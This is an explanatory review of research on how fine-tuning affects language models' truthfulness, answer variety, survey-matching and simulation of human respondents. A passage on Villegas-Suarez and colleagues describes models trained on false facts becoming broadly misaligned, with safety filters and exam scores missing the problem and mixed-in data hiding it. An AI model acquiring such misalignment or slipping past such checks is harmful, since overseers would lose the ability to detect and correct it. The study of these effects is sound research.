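Further training can also make a model's answers less varied. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B on 200 TruthfulQA questions. Liu drew ten answers per question from each version and grouped those with similar wording. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.26 groups on average, and the tuned model's into 3.58. All ten answers fell into a single group on 1 percent of questions for the base model and 28.5 percent for the tuned one.

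The grouping uses Jaccard similarity. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of adjacent character pairs in two answers, then

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

and two answers join the same cluster if $J$ is at least 0.4. "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is round" share 12 of their 21 distinct pairs, which gives 0.57, so this measure puts a false answer and a true one together. "The Earth is round" and "Our planet is a sphere" share only 4 of 34, or 0.12, so two true answers count as different. The answers in the experiment were longer than these, but adding a "not" to a long answer would barely change its score.

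Even as a measure of variety, the gap between 9.26 and 3.58 depends on the limit on answer length and on how the model was trained. Liu capped answers at 40 tokens, and in a smaller test with 50 questions, raising the cap to 200 increased the tuned model's average from 3.02 clusters to 8.30. For Tulu 3, another open model, the average was 9.46 before further training and 9.31 after it.

Two of Liu's examples show why less variety in a model's answers doesn't necessarily mean more truth. Asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the model gave the correct answer all ten times: they pass harmlessly through the body. Asked what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride, it sometimes gave the popular misquotation, "The British are coming!", and sometimes the historical version about "the Regulars". Training that removed this variety could help or do harm, depending on which version remained.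 In another of Liu's experiments, a small model acting as judge marked 54.6 percent of answers correct across 790 questions, so there were many wrong answers that a model could end up giving every time.

More varied answers don't necessarily match public opinion better either. A base model's nine differently worded answers may not correspond to nine beliefs that people hold, let alone reflect how common each belief is. Sorensen and colleagues found that further training usually moves models away from survey results. For common misconceptions, that may be an improvement, but we can only tell by checking the answers against the facts.

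### Myths about autism

A model can also differ from the public by being wrong more often. In *When Machines Get It Wrong*, Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026) gave 28 statements about autism to 178 people in Spain and to three models. Eighteen were myths, such as "Autistic people have no empathy", and ten were facts, including two repeats to check consistency. People rated their agreement on a five-point scale, and the researchers converted the models' replies into percentages of agreement. They reported an error rate of 36.2 percent for the people and 44.8 percent for the models together (41.6 for GPT-4, 44.1 for Claude and 48.7 for Gemini).

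The participants were not typical of Spain's population. The researchers recruited them in May 2025 through social media, university networks and personal contacts. Almost nine in ten had a university education, and about one in five was close to someone with autism. The study describes the models only as versions from May 2025, and all three companies have since released several newer generations, so its results are weak evidence about current models.

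The study lists how many people agreed with each statement, and those figures imply an average error rate of about 24 percent, well below the reported 36.2 percent. Treating neutral answers differently might account for some of the gap, but the paper doesn't explain it. It gives no model results for individual statements, so readers can't recalculate the comparison. Some statements are also loosely worded. Someone who agrees that autistic people "do not adapt to changes" may mean only that many find change difficult.

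If the reported totals are roughly right, the models were neither truthful nor matched to the people surveyed. Each statement has only two outcomes, right or wrong, so its total variation distance is the difference between the models' error rate and people's. The average distance is therefore at least 8.6 percentage points, the difference between the overall error rates. It is larger if the models did better than people on some statements and worse on others, as the researchers report. The models were better at rejecting the claims that screen use causes autism and that all autistic people are the same, while people did better on claims about empathy, repetitive behaviour and school.

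Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel suggest that the medical literature clearly refutes the claims the models rejected, while much writing about autistic people's social lives focuses on what they supposedly lack. People can correct that impression by knowing an autistic person, but a model has only the text. If this explanation is right, the errors are imitative falsehoods, but the researchers didn't examine any training data, so it is a guess.

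On these totals, a model matched to the 178 respondents would have made fewer errors than the three models did. This favours matching, but only weakly, because the matched model would still be wrong more than a third of the time and its accuracy would depend on having picked a well-educated group to copy. Fine-tuning it on survey data from a less informed group would teach it that group's myths. A model that followed the research on autism would avoid both problems.

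### What factual replies can change

An assistant that mirrors the beliefs of its users' population also gives up the chance to correct them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) measured how much correction can change beliefs in two experiments with 2,193 US adults who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and their reasons for believing it. A model restated the belief in a sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). After discussing the theory with an AI that argued against it, the participant rated the sentence again.

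In the first experiment, which used GPT-4, average belief fell by 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6. In the second, which used GPT-5.2, it fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points for people who talked to the AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

In the first experiment, the researchers also varied the AI's instructions to find out what caused the drop in belief. When they told it to inform people instead of persuading them, belief still fell by 11.6 points. When they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points, even though the AI still said the theory was false. Those conversations averaged 0.7 specific factual claims, compared with about 13 in the other conditions. Roughly halving the length of the replies did not noticeably weaken the effect. In the second experiment, a single tailored message retained an estimated 79 percent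 of the effect.

The experiments could detect only large differences between most versions, so friendliness or back-and-forth conversation may still help a little. The no-evidence instruction also removed several things at once, including sources and precise detail. Most participants went on believing, and in the second experiment, 23 percent of those who started above the midpoint of the scale ended below it after the full conversation.

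Costello and colleagues did not test an assistant that mirrors public opinion, but their results allow a rough estimate of how much less it would lower belief. A model matched to the 2025 Carsey survey would reject the claim about hidden evidence of alien visitors in only a quarter of conversations. If those replies came with good evidence and lowered belief by 13 points, and the other replies had no effect, the average fall would be a little over 3 points. The actual fall could be smaller, since the model would agree with the claim in 38 percent of conversations, possibly with supporting arguments.

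An assistant that contradicts people can persuade even those who distrust AI, which weakens one argument for mirroring. When Costello and colleagues pooled the second experiment with two earlier ones, trust did make a difference. But for people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average, the conversations still lowered belief by 10.7 points more than an unrelated chat did.

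## Training models on opinion surveys

Researchers already train models to match opinion surveys so that the models can stand in for respondents, and some have checked how this training affects the models' other answers. If the effects spread beyond the survey's own questions, training a model to match people's political opinions could make it less accurate about chemistry. Otherwise, a developer could leave factual questions out of the training and lose little accuracy on them.

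### Survey shares as the target

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, gives the example of a Pew question about how high a priority increasing education spending should be for the US government. In the survey, 53.8 percent of people chose A (a top priority), 34.0 percent B (important, but not a top priority), 8.2 percent C (a lower priority) and 3.9 percent D (should not be done). During training, the model receives the question and the lettered options without the percentages. The training program reads the probability of each letter as the next token, computes a loss, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this for the other questions, over many passes.

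The loss is the cross-entropy that developers also use to train base models, with survey shares in place of frequencies in text:

$$L = -\sum_v P(v \mid x)\,\log Q(v \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $v$ runs over the letters, $P$ is the share of people who chose a letter and $Q$ is the model's probability for it. Suppose the model starts by giving A 97 percent and every other letter 1 percent. Its loss on the education question is 3.09 bits. An even split would give 2.00 bits, and the survey's own shares give 1.49. No other probabilities can do better, because the loss is the sum of two terms:

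$$L = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$$

$H(P)$ is the entropy of the answer distribution, which is low when nearly everyone agrees and high when opinion is split. It depends only on the survey, so training can't change it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the survey shares. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this divergence as its loss, which pushes the model in exactly the same direction as cross-entropy does.

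We can also work out how hard each question pushes. With natural logarithms, the slope of the loss with respect to a letter's score $z_v$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = Q(v \mid x) - P(v \mid x)$$

so training lowers the score of any letter that has more probability than its share and raises the others. In the example, A has 43 points too many. The push on it shrinks as its probability falls and stops at 53.8 percent.

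The same thing happens on a question of fact. If a model gives "round" a probability of 98 percent, and the training set includes a flat-Earth survey in which 80 percent of respondents answered "round", training lowers the model's probability for the true answer to 80 percent.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) describes models trained instead to predict how a particular kind of respondent would answer the World Values Survey. It reports that this training raised accuracy by 8.2 to 14.6 percentage points but narrowed the spread of answers, because the models moved toward the most common answer for each kind of person. The most accurate model predicted the respondent's answer 57.9 percent of the time, but its answers had only half the spread of human answers. On a question that most people get wrong, a model like this would attribute the popular error to more people than actually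 hold it.

### What the trained models reproduce

Cao and colleagues trained seven open models on results from the World Values Survey, using prompts that asked how someone from a given country would answer. They scored each model as one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its predicted distribution of answers and the actual one, so 1 is a perfect match. Training raised the average score of Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.613 to 0.823 on question-country pairs that were not in its training data. The trained model scored higher on familiar questions for new countries (0.88 to 0.89) than on new questions (about 0.78).

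Most of the gain had little to do with the country named in the prompt. When Cao and colleagues replaced it with a random one, the trained model still scored 0.786. The model had apparently learned more about how survey answers are usually distributed across the options than about what people in Andorra or Kenya think.

When training covers a single question, the model mostly reproduces the sample it trained on. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, trained models on small samples from larger surveys and compared their output with the full results. For the open model Qwen3-4B, ordinary training reduced the average Wasserstein distance from the full results from 0.808 to 0.121. Reporting the sample's own percentages gave 0.135, which led them to question whether the model was worth using. Their own method, which adds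 a stage for learning how answers shift between groups, reached 0.106. If the sample contained a misconception, a model trained in the ordinary way to match answer shares would reproduce it at roughly the rate found in the sample.

Some researchers want models to reproduce the public's mistaken beliefs. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned survey simulators on small pilot samples from a survey about COVID-19 misinformation, and judged this a balanced way to recover several statistical features of the wider population. Such a simulator should repeat false claims about COVID-19 as often as people do, which would make it a bad source of medical advice.

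### From opinion questions to exam questions

Jo then tested whether the training damages unrelated knowledge. Jo trained Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, which has about a billion parameters and is very small by current standards, on 70 percent of the OpinionQA questions, used 15 percent to choose the best version, and kept 15 percent for testing. The original model's mean Wasserstein distance to the survey was 0.22 over the whole dataset. After training, the distance was 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on the test questions, so most of the improvement carried over to opinion questions the model had not seen.

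Part of the original gap came from overconfidence. Jo also tried temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by one number before the softmax. Scores of 2 and 1 normally give probabilities of 73 and 27 percent, but after division by 2 they give 62 and 38 percent. Choosing one number for all the questions cut the mean distance from 0.22 to 0.17 without retraining. Choosing the best number for each question cut it to 0.11, but that requires already having the survey result for every question.

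Jo then tested the trained model on MMLU, a standard set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics, including law, mathematics and medicine. Each question has one right answer, and Jo counted the letter with the highest score as the model's choice. In almost all of the 15 topics picked at random for display, the model answered fewer questions correctly after training and spread its probability more evenly over the letters.

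The loss of accuracy is more worrying than the wider spread. Temperature scaling also spreads probability more evenly, but it never changes which letter comes first, so it would not have changed these scores. Training on opinions must have changed which letter came first on some questions, and more of those changes went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

Jo's explanation is that OpinionQA and MMLU both require a letter as the answer, so training the model to spread its probability over letters may have disrupted its use of letters elsewhere. Consistent with this, Jo found no discernible difference between the two versions of the model when generating 100 replies to each of eight open questions, such as what the capital of France is and what the scientific method is. Eight questions are far too few to test a model's knowledge, but the results suggest that the damage did not affect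 its ordinary writing.

A second experiment gave the opposite result. Jo trained the same model on answers from *Family Feud*, an American game show in which contestants guess how 100 people answered a question. When asked to name something people read besides books, 49 said magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards. Because the answers are words, the training has to match shares at each token. If an answer has two tokens, the model learns how often people's answers begin with the first, and then how often the second follows it. Jo gave the first token extra weight because an error there makes the rest of the answer wrong too.

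The model's match with people's answers improved less on *Family Feud* than on OpinionQA. On test questions, the total variation distance fell by 0.07 to 0.67, and for a fifth of the questions the trained model still produced none of the answers people had given. But its MMLU scores rose across the topics shown, and its probabilities became more concentrated. Jo suggests that training on words left the model's use of answer letters intact, and that *Family Feud* answers contain everyday knowledge closer to what MMLU tests. The training did harm the model's writing, as about a third of its short stories broke off early and its jokes stopped before the punchline.

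These experiments show that matching a human distribution doesn't have to lower exam scores, but not why one dataset lowered them and the other didn't. The datasets differ in format, subject and loss function, and Jo says it is unclear how to test the explanations more rigorously. One possible check is to train on OpinionQA with the percentages shuffled among the options. If MMLU scores fell just as far, the opinions themselves would not be the cause. Jo trained only once on each dataset, so we also can't tell how much the scores would vary between runs on the same data. A model with a billion parameters may also lose knowledge more easily than one hundreds of times larger.

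Even if factual questions are left out of the training data, training on opinion surveys may still change a model's answers to them. Jo trained separate copies of a model on Pew questions about single topics, such as religion or the environment, and tested each copy on the other topics. In nearly every case, the copy moved closer to public opinion on the topic it had not trained on. Training on questions about COVID-19 had one of its largest effects on questions about trust in institutions and misinformation. All of these were survey questions, so we don't know whether answers to plain factual questions would shift too.

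*The Moltbook Files* (2026) offers some evidence from training on what people write, though not on surveys. It describes models fine-tuned on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and on a Reddit dataset of the same size for comparison. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell by a similar amount with both datasets, and fell further with heavier training. Training on ordinary people's Reddit posts therefore made these models less truthful, as one would expect if they were picking up popular errors along with the style.

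### Where people agree and where they divide

The largest comparison of simulated and real answers seems at first to offer a way out. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets of human answers, from moral dilemmas and gambles to political surveys and general-knowledge tests, with participants from more than 130 countries. They tested 45 models on how well they predict a group's answers. The score compares a model's total variation distance with that of an even split $U$:

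$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TV}(P,U)}\right)$$

A perfect match scores 100 and predicting an even split scores 0. In practice, the denominator is averaged over each dataset so that the formula still works when people really are evenly split. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and ten of the 45 models scored below 0. All 45 date from 2025 or earlier.

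Hu and colleagues then compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, sorting the questions by normalized entropy. This is the entropy of people's answers divided by the highest value possible for the number of options, so 0 means everyone agrees and 1 means their answers are split evenly across the options. Where people largely agreed, instruction tuning improved the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as people became more divided and vanished at a normalized entropy of about 0.8. Above that, the tuned models did worse than the base models.

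Their explanation is that training a model to predict text favours covering every common answer, while training it on rewards favours settling on one. Settling on one answer works only for questions on which people agree.

Part of the difference may come from how the researchers collected the answers. They read token probabilities from the base models but had the tuned models state percentages, because tuned models did much worse with token probabilities. A statistical analysis of the scores attributes a gain of 6.46 points to tuning itself and a loss of 1.74 points to the narrower spread of answers that tuning produces, for a net gain of 4.72. Hu and colleagues think the gain comes from better instruction-following, but some of it could also come from stating percentages.

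Entropy can't reliably separate factual questions, which instruction tuning might suit, from opinion questions, which survey matching might suit. It depends only on the sizes of the shares, so it measures how much people agree, not whether they are right. If 80 percent of people say the Earth is round and the rest divide equally between "flat" and "Not sure", the normalized entropy is 0.58. It would also be 0.58 if 80 percent said "flat" and the rest divided equally between the other two answers.

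People can also be divided on a question that has a settled answer:

| Answers | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|
| A false claim that 95% accept and 5% reject | 0.29 |
| Shape of the Earth: 80% round, 10% flat, 10% not sure | 0.58 |
| Spending on education: 53.8%, 34.0%, 8.2%, 3.9% | 0.74 |
| A misconception that 70% accept and 30% reject | 0.88 |
| Hidden evidence of alien visitors: 38% agree, 37% unsure, 25% disagree | 0.98 |

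By this measure, priorities for education spending look more settled than whether governments are hiding alien visitors. For a question with two options, the 0.8 threshold is reached when about three people in four agree. A rule that used this threshold would match the public on the 70–30 misconception and so give a false answer to seven users in ten. On the nearly universal error in the first row, it would select the model that better predicts the consensus, even though the consensus is wrong.

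Some of the 20 datasets contain factual questions, such as whether Emily Dickinson was a famous poet. The comparison by entropy doesn't separate the cases where most people were right from those where most were wrong. Hu and colleagues report that even the best models often predicted belief in conspiracy theories less accurately than an even split would. They suspect that safety training makes it harder for models to simulate unusual views. Such poor predictions would also be a problem for second-order reports, since users can't learn from a model how common a false belief is if its estimate is worse than an even split.

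A model's knowledge does not generally seem to conflict with its ability to simulate public opinion. Across eight models, the score for predicting people's answers correlated at 0.94 with the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam Jo used. The sample is small, and more capable models tend to be better at most things. But the result suggests that a developer can get a good account of public opinion from a knowledgeable model, without the damage that comes from making the model give the public's answers as its own.

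### Training on answers that the model represents as false

A model could keep its exam scores and still become misaligned. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers, and the copies became more misaligned on unrelated questions as the answers became more absurd. The mildest trivia answers put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and the most extreme had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. Before training, they also measured how much probability the original model gave to each kind of wrong answer. Copies trained on less probable answers became more misaligned, with correlations above 0.8 in all four subjects on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on the other.

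Their experiment with twelve facts from the news is closer to what a developer might do by accident, because each copy learned only one falsehood. One copy learned that Remain won the 2016 referendum and that Britain never left the European Union. For comparison, another copy learned the true outcome from the same questions. The researchers then scored true and false statements about the fact with their probe, and calculated

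$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\text{mean score of true statements} - \text{mean score of false statements}}{\text{standard deviation on unrelated statements}}$$

A high value means that the model still represents the true outcome as true, even though its answers assert the false one. This gap closely tracked misalignment when the training data came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood. When the data instead described a world in which the false outcome had happened, most copies ended below zero. These copies were less misaligned, but they now represented the false outcome as true, as well as asserting it in their answers.

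Neither exam scores nor content filters would have caught the problem. For the two facts with reported MMLU scores, the trained copies scored within about one point of the original model. Llama Guard, a safety filter, flagged at most 2.2 percent of any false-fact dataset. But it and a second model acting as judge flagged 76 to 99 percent of openly harmful medical and financial advice. A survey of popular beliefs about vaccines or vitamins would probably look just as harmless to such filters as the false-fact datasets did.

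These experiments did not test popular errors. A model generated the wrong answers in the first set, and the researchers invented the false outcomes in the second. Popular errors could do less damage, because they are plausible and models have read them many times. If a model gives some probability to the idea that we use only a tenth of our brains, training it to agree creates less conflict than training it to say the Eiffel Tower is in the sea. But training a model to affirm a misconception it firmly rejects would recreate the condition that produced the most misalignment, and newer models probably reject more misconceptions.

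The smaller share of false answers in a survey target should weaken the effect, but may also make it harder to detect. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite earlier work in which mixing harmless data into the training data hid misalignment from general tests, though the misalignment still appeared on prompts that resembled the harmful data. Their own results come from one fine-tuning method and two model families, Qwen and Gemma.

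The wording of the prompt may matter as much as the dose. Before training, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues removed the instruction to answer falsely from the prompts, so their models learned to state falsehoods as plain answers. Jo's prompts also contained only the question and its options. Cao and colleagues asked how someone from a named country would answer, and a model can state a falsehood in reply without contradicting its own estimate of the truth. None of them trained two copies of a model on the same survey of misconceptions, one with the population named in the prompt and one without, and compared how truthful and how misaligned the copies became.

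## Simulated survey respondents who know too much

A researcher who wants to know how people misunderstand compound interest needs respondents who misunderstand it. A language model standing in for those respondents is no help if it gets every question right. In practice, simulated respondents have often answered factual questions more accurately than the people they represent, a problem researchers call the hyper-accuracy distortion.

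### Exact answers to obscure questions

The name comes from *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023), which repeated four well-known human experiments with OpenAI's models in place of the participants. In three of them, the largest model tested behaved roughly as people had. For example, in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, an authority figure tells participants to give electric shocks. 75 of 100 simulated participants continued to the end, compared with 26 of 40 real ones.

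The fourth experiment was about the wisdom of crowds, the finding that the middle guess of a large group is often close to the truth even when most individual guesses are far off. Aher and colleagues took five general-knowledge questions from an earlier study with 52 human participants and wrote five more. They created 1,500 simulated participants by combining 500 surnames with the titles Mr, Ms and Mx. Each prompt described a named person who had to make their best guess without looking anything up, and the model filled in the number.

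When people were asked for the melting point of aluminium, which is 660 degrees Celsius, their median answer was 240, and the middle half of their answers covered a range of 532 degrees. When three of the models, text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4, simulated the respondents, the middle half of the answers were all exactly 660. For the number of Earth days in a year on Mars, the median human answer was 365, while the median for each of the same three models was the correct figure, 687. Simulated crowds this accurate can't be used to study how averaging removes individual errors.

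Aher and colleagues suspected that training models to be more truthful had caused the distortion. To check, they also tested davinci, an early base model, and found that the distortion was stronger in versions that had presumably had more of this training. This fits their suspicion, but OpenAI had not published how the versions differed, so something else could have changed too. Davinci was less accurate than the later models, but it didn't reproduce people's mistakes either. Its median for aluminium was 435 degrees, and the middle half of its answers covered 887 degrees, a much wider range than the human one.

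Those models are now old, but the distortion has also appeared in newer ones. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-14B to simulate people over 50 who had taken part in a European survey on health, ageing and retirement. Each simulated person corresponded to a real respondent in France, Germany or Spain, so the researchers could compare the two sets of answers directly. One version of the prompt gave only seven demographic facts about the person, such as age, income and education. The other added the person's answers to about 175 other survey questions.

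One held-out question was how much a savings account would hold after two years if it started with €2,000 and earned 10 percent interest a year. The right answer is $2000 \times 1.1^2 = 2420$, but a common mistake is to add €200 twice and answer €2,400. With the demographic prompt, nearly every simulated person gave the right answer, and the total variation distance from the real answers was 0.58. Because the simulated answers were almost all the same, roughly 58 percent of the real respondents must have answered wrongly or said they didn't know. With the longer prompt, more of the simulated people made the simple-interest mistake and the distance fell to 0.37, but they were still more accurate than the real respondents.

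Neither version reproduced the "don't know" answers. On a question about how much financial risk they would take, the simulated people with the longer prompt never answered "don't know" or refused. This matters because someone who doesn't know how interest works may need different help from someone who is sure of the wrong answer. If a government tested a leaflet about compound interest on the demographic version, it would conclude that hardly anyone needed the leaflet.

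### Telling the model what the person doesn't know

In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the term "knowledge leakage" for cases where facts that the described person could not know affect the simulated answer. They found that writing the person's ignorance into the prompt isn't enough to prevent it.

Leakage is hard to detect when a question asks for a rating, because there is no right answer to check. Lee and colleagues therefore paired each real item with an invented one that looked similar. For example, they paired the supplement psyllium husk with "Psyllyer humb". The same simulated person rated both on a seven-point scale. If the model's information about the real item didn't affect the ratings, they should be about the same.

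They built 178 such pairs from supplements, skincare, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organisations, then collected over 145,000 ratings from five models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's Gemini 3.5 families. In the main condition, they stated in the prompt that the simulated person had never heard of the item. When asked directly, in a separate test of 24 real items on two of the models, the simulated people did not claim to know the item in any of the 96 replies from each model. Even so, the 88 real items with a good record scored on average 0.324 points higher than their invented twins. The gap was positive for all five models, ranging from 0.188 to 0.407, and 72 of the 88 items scored higher than their twins.

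For the 90 items with a bad record, the average gap was only 0.077, too small to distinguish from zero. This doesn't rule out leakage, because opposite effects in different subjects offset each other in the average. Hazardous household chemicals scored 0.565 points below their twins when the question was about safety. Brands with a bad record scored 0.631 points above theirs when the question was about buying from the company, perhaps because a known company seems a better choice than one that doesn't exist.

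Lee and colleagues separate these effects with a little algebra. Let $d_{\text{pos}}$ and $d_{\text{neg}}$ be the average gaps for items with good and bad records. Suppose that every real item gets the same boost $F$ for seeming familiar, and that its record adds or subtracts the same amount $S$. Then

$$F = \frac{d_{\text{pos}} + d_{\text{neg}}}{2} \qquad S = \frac{d_{\text{pos}} - d_{\text{neg}}}{2}$$

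Ratings of household chemicals mainly followed what is known about each chemical ($F$ = −0.14, $S$ = 0.425), while ratings of brands mainly followed familiarity ($F$ = 0.568, $S$ = −0.063). The calculation assumes that the two effects are additive, and the researchers noticed the difference between chemicals and brands only after seeing the results.

The leakage is fairly small compared with the effect knowledge can have on these ratings. When the prompt described an expert who was free to use their knowledge, good and bad items differed by at least 2.8 points. Part of the apparent leakage may not come from stored knowledge. "Husk" is an ordinary word that suggests something natural, while "humb" suggests nothing, so a real person who had never heard of either product might also prefer psyllium husk. Lee and colleagues accept that the form of the words could explain some of the difference,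 and they had no human ratings for comparison. Their results are stronger evidence that asking a simulated person what they know is a poor check than of how wrong a whole simulated survey would be.

A simulated person can also start with a realistic mistake but correct it too easily. Trainee teachers could practise on simulated students, for instance, but only if the students respond realistically to teaching. Suppose a student subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column and gets 63 for 82 − 25. Explaining borrowing should help much more than addressing a different mistake or just saying that the answer is wrong.

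Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, gave these three kinds of feedback to seven open models with between 4 billion and 120 billion parameters. They counted how often each model changed to the right answer, and combined the results in a Selective Flip Score:

$$\mathrm{SFS} = F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$$

Here $F_T$ is the share of answers corrected after feedback on the actual mistake, $F_M$ after feedback on a different mistake, and $F_G$ after being told only that the answer was wrong. On one set of arithmetic problems, these shares for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B were 96, 94 and 93 percent, which gives a score of about 0.02. No model scored above 0.14, even when prompted to consider whether the feedback was relevant. A trainee who practised on these students would get the false impression that any feedback works.

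Models that were better at the problems were generally worse at simulating the student, because any sign of an error led them to solve the problem again. The prompts gave the student's wrong answer without naming the misconception behind it, but that doesn't fully explain why the models didn't stick to the misconception. When Do and colleagues had the models explain their wrong answer first, several gave an explanation that fitted the misconception well and still dropped it after irrelevant feedback.

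It's less clear what score a realistic student should get, because some real students find their own mistake when a teacher tells them to try again, and Do and colleagues did not give real students the same feedback. A good simulator would probably score below the maximum of 1, but presumably well above 0.02.

### Getting the mistakes back

Giving the model more information about each person helps somewhat. Across 15 questions in the retirement study, the average total variation distance fell from 0.422 with the demographic prompt to 0.280 with the longer one. Garzón and colleagues also measured how well the model predicted each individual's answer, using an F1 score, where 1 is perfect. On the interest question, the longer prompt raised this score only from 0.23 to 0.28. The model made more mistakes overall with the longer prompt, but still predicted poorly which people would make them.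 A conventional statistical model trained on other respondents' answers to the same question reached 0.42. The longer prompt also requires interviewing each person first to collect about 175 answers.

Information about a group's beliefs is easier to get. Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) used it in *BELIEFSIM* to predict whether individual Americans would believe particular news claims. They gave seven models the most common answers from a person's demographic group to World Values Survey questions on subjects such as religion and trust in science. On a standard misinformation test in which 409 people each judged 100 claims, the models' average accuracy was 90.9 percent with beliefs and demographics and 88.9 percent with no information about the person. On a harder set of rumours judged by 318 people, the same information raised accuracy from 56.8 to 65.6 percent. Demographic information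 alone made the predictions worse.

These gains are probably optimistic, because the figures use whichever category of beliefs worked best. The 88.9 percent also shows why accuracy can be misleading here. A model given no information about a person can still predict most of their judgements if nearly everyone judges the claims the same way. Most of its correct predictions could then be about people who got the answer right, but the simulation is meant to identify who gets it wrong. Scoring the model separately on claims that people misjudged would be more informative.

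Further training can make a larger difference. Borah and colleagues first trained a small added component to predict how demographic groups answer the World Values Survey, and then another to predict whether a person would believe a claim. With Qwen2.5-14B, this two-stage training reached 92.4 percent accuracy on participants from a later study, compared with 72.0 percent for ordinary one-stage training. The main worry about training a model on popular misconceptions is that its answers to ordinary questions will change. They should not change here when someone uses the model without the added components, because the underlying model stayed fixed throughout.

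Do and colleagues trained two smaller models on examples of students who correct their answer only when the feedback addresses their mistake. This raised the Selective Flip Score of Qwen3-4B by 0.555 on the arithmetic problems and by 0.250 on a set of real multiple-choice questions with more finely divided misconceptions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were 0.447 and 0.090. Models can therefore learn to hold on to a mistake, at least in mathematics. The score doesn't measure whether a model trained this way also becomes more willing to state falsehoods when it isn't playing a student.

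Another option is to avoid instruction-tuned models. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that base models are better suited to simulating people, because they learn from text by many different authors. They describe what a person might write next as a mixture over possible speakers:

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

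where $u$ is the next remark, $c$ is the conversation so far and $z$ stands for the speaker's character, beliefs and goals. If the conversation contains signs of someone who is confused about money, speakers who would get the interest question wrong become more probable. Instruction tuning replaces much of this mixture with a single helpful voice.

Kang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of seven open models on five collections of real conversations. The tuned versions assigned much lower probability to people's replies than to their own, while base models assigned similar probabilities to both. This is good evidence that base models write more like people, but it doesn't show that they reproduce what people do and don't know. Davinci's answers about aluminium were also varied, yet they didn't match human answers. In Hu and colleagues' SimBench results, base models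 did better only on questions where people were strongly divided.

Base models can also wander off the subject or lose track of what the person wants. Kang and colleagues therefore propose a tandem model, in which a base model drafts several replies and an instruction-tuned supervisor chooses one without rewriting it. In their experiments, this gave the best overall combination of accuracy and variety.

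On a factual question, however, a well-informed supervisor might simply pick the correct draft, which would bring the hyper-accuracy back. To prevent this, the supervisor could let a fact through only with the probability that such a person would know it. The details of this rule matter. Suppose 42 percent of savers can work out compound interest, but 90 percent of the base model's drafts are right. The supervisor accepts every wrong draft, accepts a right one with a probability of 0.42, and asks for another draft whenever it rejects one. The share of final answers that are right is then

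$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.42}{0.9 \times 0.42 + 0.1} \approx 0.79$$

This is nearly twice the target, because most of the replacement drafts are also correct. The supervisor would do better to decide first whether this person knows the answer, with a 0.42 probability that they do, and then look for a draft that fits. That gives the right share of correct answers as long as the base model produces some wrong drafts. Those drafts would still need to contain the mistakes that people actually make.

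The rule also needs a good estimate of how many people know each fact. A survey could provide one, but then the researcher would already have the result the simulation was supposed to predict. Even correct percentages wouldn't be enough to produce believable people, because what a person knows has to stay consistent across the interview. If the supervisor decided what the respondent knows separately for each question, a simulated saver might fail to work out compound interest and then explain it perfectly two questions later.

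### Whose belief the answer reports

If these methods worked, a model would answer "€2,400" even though its own best estimate was €2,420. This looks like the dishonesty that distributional pluralism leads to on factual questions, but there is an important difference in what the reader takes the answer to mean. To a customer who asks how much is in an account, "€2,400" is a claim about the account:

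$$A: \text{the account holds €2,400}$$

A researcher who has asked how a particular kind of saver would answer reads the same words as a claim about that saver:

$$R: \text{a saver like this would answer €2,400}$$

In the simulation the model states $R$, so honesty requires it to believe $R$ but not $A$. The model can be confident, without contradiction, that the account holds €2,420 and that many savers would say €2,400. Likewise, an actor who plays a flat-Earther isn't lying, because the audience knows that the lines belong to the character.

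The same argument implies that a simulation can mislead by being too accurate. If a thousand simulated people all know the melting point of aluminium, their answers are correct about aluminium but together give a false picture of what people know. The answers are also dishonest if the model's own best estimate is that few people know it. In a small example from fiction, Aher and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old who estimates how long it would take to get to the moon. The child correctly divided 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour to get 3,982 hours, but we learn very little about five-year-olds from this.

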